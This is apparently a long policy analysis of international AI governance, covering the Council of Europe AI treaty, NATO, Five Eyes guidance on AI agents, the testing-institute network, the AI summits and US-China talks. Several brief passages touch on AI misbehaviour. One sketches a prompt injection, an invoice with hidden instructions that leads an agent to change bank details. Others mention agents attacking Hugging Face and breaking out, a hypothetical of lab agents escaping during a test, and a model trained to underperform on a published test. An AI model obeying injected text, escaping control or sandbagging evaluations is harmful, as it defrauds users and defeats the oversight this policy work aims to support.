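The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, and it requires parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects should get enough information to challenge its use and an effective way to complain.

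Countries from outside Europe helped negotiate the treaty. The first ten signatories, in September 2024, included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Albania became the 21st in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Kerry and colleagues greatly overstate the number of signatories when they say that all 46 member states and 36 others signed.

Signing the treaty only expresses an intention, and a party is not bound until it ratifies. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing, and was still the only party to have done so in June. The Council of Europe explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, the treaty would apply from 1 July.

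The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three required from member states. Although the Council of Europe counts every G7 member as having signed, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list France, Germany or Italy as separate signatories. They seem to take part only through the EU, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway or Britain.

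Even once in force, the treaty will leave out most of what concerns security agencies. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside its scope altogether. A party must address risks from private companies, but it can either apply the treaty's duties to them or take other measures. This choice was a compromise, as American negotiators had wanted companies left out.

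If an AI system wrongly places a traveller on a watch list and the government says that the list protects national security, it need not give her the treaty's right to information and complaint. In Europe she may have another remedy, because the European Court of Human Rights hears cases about surveillance and ruled against Britain's bulk interception of messages in 2021. An American or Japanese traveller could not take her own government to that court, so the national security exemption matters most in the countries whose participation it helped to secure.

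### NATO's principles and its purchases

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, covers much of what the Council of Europe leaves out. Its AI strategy of October 2021 set six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (people can detect unwanted behaviour and switch a system off) and bias reduction. A revised strategy in July 2024 took account of generative AI and called for a network of test facilities across the alliance.

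The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has met since 2023 and includes representatives of the allies, is responsible for putting the principles into practice. Its first task was to develop a certification standard that developers and armed forces could use to check their systems. Explainability is the hardest part, because a strict standard would exclude the most capable models and a loose one would accept explanations that may be false. A standard based on tests and human control would be more realistic.

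NATO can't punish an ally that ignores its six principles for responsible use of AI, and each ally controls its own forces. NATO has more influence as a customer. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform made by the American company Palantir, in a procurement that took only six months. Allied headquarters now have to learn the same system and connect their data to it, which probably affects their daily work more than the principles do.

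Mügge expected NATO to gain influence over questions that the European Commission once handled, and for military AI he was largely right. But NATO had no visible role when the US government switched off two commercial models in June 2026. The alliance also depends on American companies for its tools, so a stronger NATO does not necessarily give Europeans more control.

### Advice from the intelligence partners

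In May 2026 six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents. These five countries, often called the Five Eyes, have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. Most of the agencies belong to intelligence services.

Agents create a security problem that ordinary software mostly avoids. Suppose a firm lets an agent read its email and pay its bills, and an attacker sends an invoice that contains hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank details. The agent may follow them, because it reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. No one has stolen a password, and every payment is within the agent's permissions. The usual defence is to give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep records of what it does and make a person approve unusual payments.

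The five countries are well placed to write such advice. Their agencies see attacks that victims have not made public, and can draw on these attacks in their recommendations without revealing the source. Other governments and large companies often adopt their guidance because it is free and competent. In 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines on secure AI development that the British and American agencies had led the work on.

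However, it is only advice, and it did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face two months later. Some of the agencies can give binding instructions to their own governments' departments, but not to an AI laboratory.

### The institutes drop the word "safety"

Government bodies that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports.

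Two institutes can test the same model and get different results because they phrased questions differently, used different languages or gave the model different tools. The network runs joint tests to find out how much these choices affect the results.

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial on an open model from Meta.
- In February 2025 members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
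- In July 2025 they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as Australia's Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes.

The United States is missing from the lists of participants in the second and third exercises, but it returned for the discussion of methods. NIST (2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing unit, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft practices for automated tests. In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to the automated evaluation of language models. CAISI has a reason to exaggerate its part, but the sequence of events suggests that a small agency can have considerable influence abroad by bringing a draft. CAISI has also promised to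 "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The new name drops the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. The change may make cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about which risks are serious can still agree on how to measure an error rate. But they would still have to decide what to do with the result. If the institutes all found that a model could break into a power grid, neither the network nor most of its members could delay the model's release.

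The joint tests could help countries come to accept each other's examinations of a model, the point on which Turobov disagrees with Guo and Zhang. So far the tests only compare methods, and no country has to accept another's results. If governments begin to do so, they will probably start with ordinary failures such as unsafe answers in Malay, because a government that finds a new hacking capability may not want to share the details with nine others.

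### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The network grew out of a series of summits that started in Britain. The summits' official subject changed from safety to action to impact, and different governments objected each time.

| Summit | Main subjects | Who agreed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious risks from frontier models | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No major AI power |
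| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, on a ministers' statement about risk thresholds | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability | About 60 governments, including China and India | The US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its use for development | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | No major AI power |

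The Bletchley declaration was easy to sign because it described dangers and promised further talks. In Seoul the ministers went further and agreed to work on shared thresholds at which risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable.

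The promise companies made at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks was voluntary, but it outlasted the summits' focus on safety. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice also calls for them. Some companies already had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit was only partly responsible for their spread, but it made it harder for opponents of legislation to call the idea impractical.

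In Paris, President Macron wanted to attract investment and share the benefits of AI more widely. The American delegation objected to excessive regulation, as Vance's speech made clear. Britain refused to sign for a different reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A few days later, it renamed its testing institute.

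The New Delhi declaration regained American and British support by relying on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance of AI at the meeting. The United States then endorsed the declaration, which was compatible with his position because the text governed very little.

The summits moved away from safety towards growth and development, while security work moved into smaller meetings. This division of labour is reasonable for governments that attend those meetings, but many do not. India, which hosted the largest summit, is not a member of the institutes' network, and most African and Latin American countries belong to none of the smaller groups.

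### The United States and China

The United States and China form the smallest group, and their talks may matter most for military AI. Kerry and colleagues argue that no wider agreement on military AI is possible unless these two countries agree first. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks covered more subjects but produced few details.

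The United States and China both have an obvious interest in keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to do this (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

In September Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials were therefore handling what is largely a security matter, and the US Treasury gained a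 diplomatic role alongside its new domestic one.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI, next due in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Neither government's passage on the agreement mentions the protocol from May. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

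An incident channel could keep a state from retaliating for an accident. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese laboratory escape during a test and damage an American bank's systems. US officials might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick message that explains the accident and helps the bank recognise the agents could prevent that response. But the sender would have to admit a failure and reveal something about its models, and the receiver would have to believe the message.

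The two governments have published few details about how this would work. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify an alert. Two months later, it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what should happen after a message is sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a discouraging precedent, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

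Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. One requires people to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other only bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The difference is large, because an autonomous drone that destroys one truck would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

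Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent insists that competition won't affect the agreement on military AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new restrictions as a test of the wider truce. Keeping chips out of the AI talks probably helped them start, but either side could still cancel a meeting in anger over chips.

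### The groups compared

| Body | Access to models and information | Power to impose penalties | Expertise and money | Acceptance by states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Extensive policy data, but no access to models | None | Large professional staff | High: governments copy its definitions into law |
| G7 Hiroshima process | What companies choose to report | None of its own | Relies on the OECD | Members support the code but keep their own powers |
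| Council of Europe convention | No right to inspect models | No fines and no court of its own | Strong in human rights law | 21 signatories but one ratification by June 2026 |
| NATO | Military information that allies decide to share | None, though it can refuse to buy a system | Common budget and technical agencies | Strong among 32 allies |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Secret intelligence about attackers | Mostly none outside their own governments | Very strong | High among the five, and others often follow their advice |
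| NAAIMES | Some members test unreleased models, by agreement with companies | None | Uneven, with Britain's institute especially strong | Ten members, without China or India |
| AI summits | None | None | Depends on the host | Broad when the text demands little |
| US–China talks | Potentially the best, since most leading developers are in the two countries | Each government can punish its own companies | Very strong on both sides | Needs only two governments, but the terms are vague |

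None of these groups can itself fine an AI company. Their influence depends on members that can, or on legislators who borrow their texts.

### Many linked institutions, or a choice for the powerful?

Kerry and colleagues think having many institutions is an advantage. They compare it to the internet, where no central body directs the traffic and data can take another route if a cable breaks. Similarly, several bodies can try different approaches to AI, and the failure of one doesn't stop the others. Some duplication is useful as an experiment. Governments can start with a small coalition and work outwards, as the OECD did when its principles reached the G20.

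The Cambridge study by Turobov and colleagues covered four bodies. In 2016 each looked at AI through its own mandate, such as trade or defence. By 2024 their approaches had grown more compatible, without formal coordination. Turobov and colleagues suggest that states with technical expertise and good diplomatic relations can act as impartial mediators between major powers.

The internet comparison has a weakness that matters for security. Overlapping routes help data get past a broken cable because everyone on the internet wants it to arrive. Governments don't always want a rule to apply to them, and a powerful state can use overlapping institutions to avoid the ones it dislikes. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and refused to sign the Paris statement, but it promotes its interests in the institutes' network and negotiates directly with Beijing. China declined to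 sign in Seoul, signed in Paris and founded an organisation of its own.

Kerry and colleagues also cite figures that make the network look less equal than their argument requires. American investment in AI totals $763 billion by one estimate, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together. The state at the centre of such a network has the leverage that Farrell and Newman describe. Losing the United States would leave a coalition with far fewer models to test, whereas it could carry on testing without Kenya.

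States sometimes choose a forum for practical reasons rather than to evade limits. The United States may have preferred to discuss incidents with China because only China could give useful warnings about Chinese models. A fair test of evasion is whether a state that avoids one body accepts a similar limit in another. The United States partly passes this test on human control of weapons, because it opposed a UN text but then accepted a loosely worded principle with China. It has accepted no outside limit on export licences in any forum.

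Redundancy is also missing for military and national security uses of AI, where it would be most valuable. At least four sets of rules or principles call for transparency in civilian AI, so a gap in one may not matter much. But the AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and the UN panel all leave out military AI, and the first two also exempt national security. If an intelligence agency misuses a model that finds software flaws, a victim can't turn from one of these to another, because the same exception applies in each.

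A single world body would not solve this, since the same governments would insist on the same exemption. For smaller states, the overlap is probably better than the realistic alternative of having fewer places to be heard. Singapore, for example, has no company that rivals OpenAI, but it has helped lead the network's joint tests since the first one, and its engineers now help decide how other countries measure whether a model is safe in Malay or Mandarin.

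## What is gained and lost when security leads?

Governments keep national security out of AI laws and treaties because they want their security agencies to handle it without outside interference. Some people want those agencies to lead on frontier AI as well. Critics raise six main objections, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### The case for security leadership

Supporters of security leadership usually start with theft. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of AI laboratories as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. The argument has a sound economic basis. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales and everyone else $20 billion in cyberattacks. Protection that costs $3 billion is worth buying for the country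 but not for the company, so the company will probably buy too little.

Security agencies also know things that companies have no legal way to find out. An intelligence service that reads a foreign spy agency's messages may learn which laboratory the spies plan to steal from and which employee they have recruited. Officials can share these details quickly with staff who already have security clearances, whereas a new law or a court case takes months.

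An opinion piece for Fox News argues that national security requires preventing harm, but US states acting alone can often only hold companies liable afterwards. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse for urgent repairs, because almost every organisation that uses software needs stronger defences within months and somebody has to decide what to fix first.

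The agencies' record supports part of this case. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it before anyone had reported an attack. But the exploit behind WannaCry also came from the NSA, which had kept the underlying flaw secret for years before the exploit was leaked. The agencies also know less about AI models than about attackers. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists (2026) roundtable worried that advanced capabilities are concentrated in companies, while the public bodies responsible for oversight lack resources.

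The case for letting security lead is strongest when the aim is to protect laboratories from spies, since that takes nothing away from ordinary users. But RAND, which studied seven US security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warns that overly strict requirements could keep small firms out and limit innovation. Most objections to security-led governance concern decisions about who may use a model, and an agency that is good at catching spies isn't necessarily the right one to make those decisions.

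### Can anyone contest a secret rule?

RUSI accepts that governments may need access to models, and that such access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. It objects to the classified threshold in the US order of June 2026, because a company or an allied government can't show that officials have misapplied a rule it can't read. Outsiders also can't tell whether a cyber review needs 30 days of early access or whether that was just the period officials negotiated. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still had not released its framework for AI models. He calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and asks which models the framework covers and who may read it.

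Defenders of secrecy can point out that published limits are easier to evade. Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the export limits, and an AI developer could train a model to do badly on a published test. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the level of danger at which a rule applies, because that level can be published without revealing the questions.

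A US federal appeals court found a compromise in a similar field in 2014. Two years earlier, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon on national-security grounds. The court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not require it to disclose classified evidence and left the final decision with the president. AI developers could have the same right, so this objection counts heavily against the current American arrangement but not against every form of security leadership.

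Clearer terms would also help. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends standard levels of access, from black-box (the tester sees only the model's answers) to white-box (the tester can also examine the model's internals). A company or agency could then publish what a "trusted partner" may do with a model, even if it kept the partners' names secret.

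### Who loses access?

The White House issued its June order on the day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos. The order lets officials examine covered models before other trusted partners do. RUSI sees the announcement as an attempt to make amends with European organisations, which the order could undermine. Conner adds that outsiders don't know whether the federal framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access its influence depends on.

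Poorer countries have less to bargain with, but they can turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. RUSI notes that Huawei already markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Restricting access to American models in order to control their capabilities can therefore leave the US with less control over how such capabilities are used. A hospital in Peru that can't use an American model to check its software may run a Chinese one on its own computers, where no American company or agency can detect misuse.

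The best argument for restricting access to a model is that it gives defenders a head start. A hospital in Peru benefits when Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix security flaws in Windows, even if the hospital never gets access to the model. But Microsoft won't check the booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote.

A head start is also short. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that freely available models have caught up enough that governments can no longer reserve hacking skills for well-meaning users. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at a few months. He expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where the developer's staff can watch and block them, and to use open ones with the safety training removed. Limits on closed models would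 then mostly hurt defenders, who outnumber attackers and can check their software before releasing it.

Saxe also notes that AI has been able to help with scam messages for several years without transforming cyberattacks. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on attacks that exploit software flaws, because criminals could always write a convincing email but few could write a good exploit. RUSI thinks closed models still have an advantage in the hardest exploitation work. A restriction of a few months with a published end date is therefore much easier to defend than one that lasts until officials decide to lift it.

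### Capture in both directions

Regulatory capture usually means that a company gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. RUSI worries about this and about governments capturing companies. Without common standards for access, each laboratory negotiates with Washington alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a nominally voluntary request. Companies can also gain, because the status of trusted partner can bring contracts and an advantage over rivals. President Trump has also favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, after the United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If the government held such stakes, officials who delayed a model could lower the value of its shares.

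There are signs of both kinds of capture. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes secret work on safety measures in August, while technology companies pitched ideas that would keep their federal contracts. An essay in Just Security notes that the US government still depends on Anthropic while openly quarrelling with it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Companies do have a reason to exaggerate, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds worth paying for. But the attack was real, and hundreds of agents took part.

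Rasser replies that the lack of a proper institution is itself a form of capture, since a private company's unchecked claim determined what happened in June. He is right that doing nothing doesn't keep politics or corporate influence out. But his argument supports any well-designed institution, civilian or military, and secrecy makes favours harder to spot.

### Does "cybersecurity" replace the argument?

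Several bills in Congress would create powers to stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who would be in charge. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, while a bill from Senator John Kennedy would give that power to private actors. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. The act's supporters do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus".

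*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) welcomes the interest in governance but warns that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard choices. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, and officials want to switch the model off because criminals are using it too. Somebody has to decide how much harm justifies the shutdown, how long it may last and whether the hospital gets a warning. Calling the shutdown a cybersecurity measure answers none of these questions, but it can make them seem like technical details.

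Fidler makes a broader version of this argument in a paper whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. She finds that policymakers have recast misinformation, children's safety on social media, competition law and even alleged misconduct by journalists as cybersecurity problems. These issues then receive the urgency and exceptional treatment that people accept for security threats.

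The objection is weaker for a model that breaks into networks, because the cybersecurity label is accurate there. Even then, the label can narrow officials' attention, as in the June order, whose threshold leaves out biology. RUSI also fears that the focus on frontier models will distract organisations from basic defences such as secure logins, protection against phishing and checks on the software they buy. A useful test is to describe a proposed power without the word "cybersecurity" and see whether the reasons for it still hold up.

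### Have discrimination, privacy and work lost attention?

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people would have little faith in a regulator whose tests covered the worries of companies and security agencies but not jobs, privacy or inequality. Their warning is a prediction, and official decisions are better evidence.

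Britain provides the clearest case, because its AI institute dropped its work on bias when it put "security" in its name. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. Many complaints about hiring software would be of this kind. Attention to discrimination clearly fell, but Trump's reasons for opposing disparate-impact claims had little to do with security. Another motive unrelated to security, costs to industry, explains much of the EU's delay to its high-risk rules and the failure of several US state bills on biased systems.

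The evidence that security takes money from other AI work is weaker. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US legislation and oversight. That is about 13 times the yearly budget of CAISI, the American testing unit. The comparison shows what the government will pay for, but not that the money came from work on privacy or discrimination. A better test would be whether the budgets and staff of equality, privacy and labour regulators have shrunk most since 2023 where security agencies took on AI.

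Security work also doesn't have to displace other work. American states are still suing over harm to children, and the European Commission is still preparing its fundamental rights assessments. The objection that security displaces other work is well supported for Britain's institute, but elsewhere it's hard to separate the effect of prioritising security from other political changes.

### Does naming an adversary prevent cooperation?

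Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a state which treats AI as a contest with a rival will spend more on the race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern shifted around 2021 and 2022 from misuse of AI in general to China in particular, and how the chip controls of October 2022 followed.

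The two governments nevertheless agreed in 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The Center for American Progress had argued before their September talks that such cooperation requires mutual self-interest but not trust. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* helps to explain how much cooperation self-interest can support. Both countries want to prevent advanced AI from acting in ways its makers didn't intend, but neither is likely to give up using AI to find unknown software flaws, recruit spies or disrupt an enemy's AI systems.

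Rivalry therefore harms talks about loss of control the least and talks about hacking, the ability that drew security agencies into AI governance, the most. Biological weapons could fall in between, because states have their own reasons to keep them from terrorists. But the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, so a shared interest is not enough without inspections.

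### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States restricted another digital technology for security reasons in the 1990s, and the results are now well documented. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, which companies could not export without a licence. Ordinary software could usually go abroad only if it used keys of 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 40-bit key has

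$$2^{40}\approx 1.1\times 10^{12}$$

possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second would get through all of them in about 13 days. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, would keep the same computer busy for far longer than the age of the universe.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using his institute's spare computing time. Foreign companies meanwhile sold their own encryption products, and a 1999 survey led by George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The US government dropped most of the export controls in January 2000.

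The controls probably helped American intelligence agencies to read some foreign messages for longer, though outsiders can't judge how much they learned. The harm lasted much longer than the policy. Many website operators kept the weak export mode so that old foreign browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers discovered the FREAK attack, which tricked some modern browsers into using that mode. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, and so was the NSA's public website.

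The history of encryption policy is also relevant to secret rules. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of the policy by a committee of 16. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. Challenging the rules in court was slow. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish encryption code and won in a federal appeals court in 1999. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before a final decision.

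AI differs from encryption in three relevant ways. First, encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, so limits on it weakened people's defences, whereas limits on a model that finds software flaws can also stop attacks. Second, a good programmer abroad could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but building a frontier model takes scarce chips and a great deal of money. Third, nobody could recall the weak encryption from millions of machines, but a company can withdraw or restore a model on its own servers overnight.

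Temporary limits on access to AI should therefore do less lasting damage than the encryption controls did, and they might achieve more. The warning applies most directly to a government that makes companies sell foreigners a weakened model, such as one that writes less secure code. Other software, including software in the United States, could come to depend on that code.

### Four ways to organise it

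Reformers have proposed several alternatives to the current mix of secret thresholds, voluntary promises and emergency orders. The table compares four of them against the six objections.

| Design | Objections it could meet | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory security review agency | Secret criteria, if the law requires publication; allies' loss of access; some capture | Poorer states' loss of access; "cybersecurity" as a catch-all; neglect of rights and work; adversarial framing |
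| Industry self-regulatory body | Secret criteria; government pressure on individual companies | Capture by industry; foreign distrust and loss of access; neglect of rights and work |
| Stronger civilian institute | Secret criteria; "cybersecurity" as a catch-all; neglect of rights, if its mandate is broad | Dependence on companies; loss of access abroad if other agencies still control exports |
| Risk-based rules in ordinary politics | Secret criteria; "cybersecurity" as a catch-all; neglect of rights and work; much of the adversarial framing | Poorer states' loss of access; capture through lobbying |

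Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, protection against regulatory capture and a path to mutual recognition with allies. The same process would apply to every developer. After a report like Amazon's, the agency could check the claim and perhaps order a fix within days instead of shutting the model down. If it accepted tests by Britain's institute, British customers might keep their access in the meantime.

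Recognition will be difficult to negotiate. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes a grand agreement on AI between the EU and the United States as unfeasible for now. The EU has not joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, although Sweden and Greece have. Recognition would not help Peru, and might make its exclusion more formal.

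The industry model is based on FINRA, which is funded by American brokerage firms and regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting standards. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's leader might still let the industry set up such a body.

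The greatest strength of industry-funded self-regulation is that companies can pay for the experts and computing power that public agencies lack. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. But Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when their income came from the companies they rated. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but fears a system that protects a few established companies.

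*AI and Global Security* (2026) offers a more hopeful precedent. In the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories began to certify the safety of products, and its standards gained force when building codes, insurers and retailers adopted them. But the insurers who backed the early laboratory wanted strict tests because they lost money when a product caused a fire, whereas an AI developer loses money when a test delays its model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let companies pay for shared testing tools but keep all industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

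The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, within the science ministry's remit. Granados Hernández reports in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that both Washington and Brussels respect the institute, and that one expert can imagine it sharing warnings about catastrophic risks with China. An American spy agency would find that much harder. However, the institute could lose some goodwill if it gained new powers. RUSI notes that laboratories hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, so Parliament would have to compel the access that companies now offer voluntarily.

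Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would bring AI into ordinary policymaking as far as possible, through duties to test and report like those in aviation and medicine. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* shows what some of this might look like, although it uses the language of national security. Civilian, security and health agencies would jointly publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, similar to the levels officials already use for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Each higher level would require stronger safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

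The scale would largely solve the problem of secret criteria, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so discrimination and jobs would need separate rules. Resident examiners would see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they could grow too close to the company. After the 2008 crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks where they worked. Rotating examiners between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but some of the knowledge that makes them useful would be lost.
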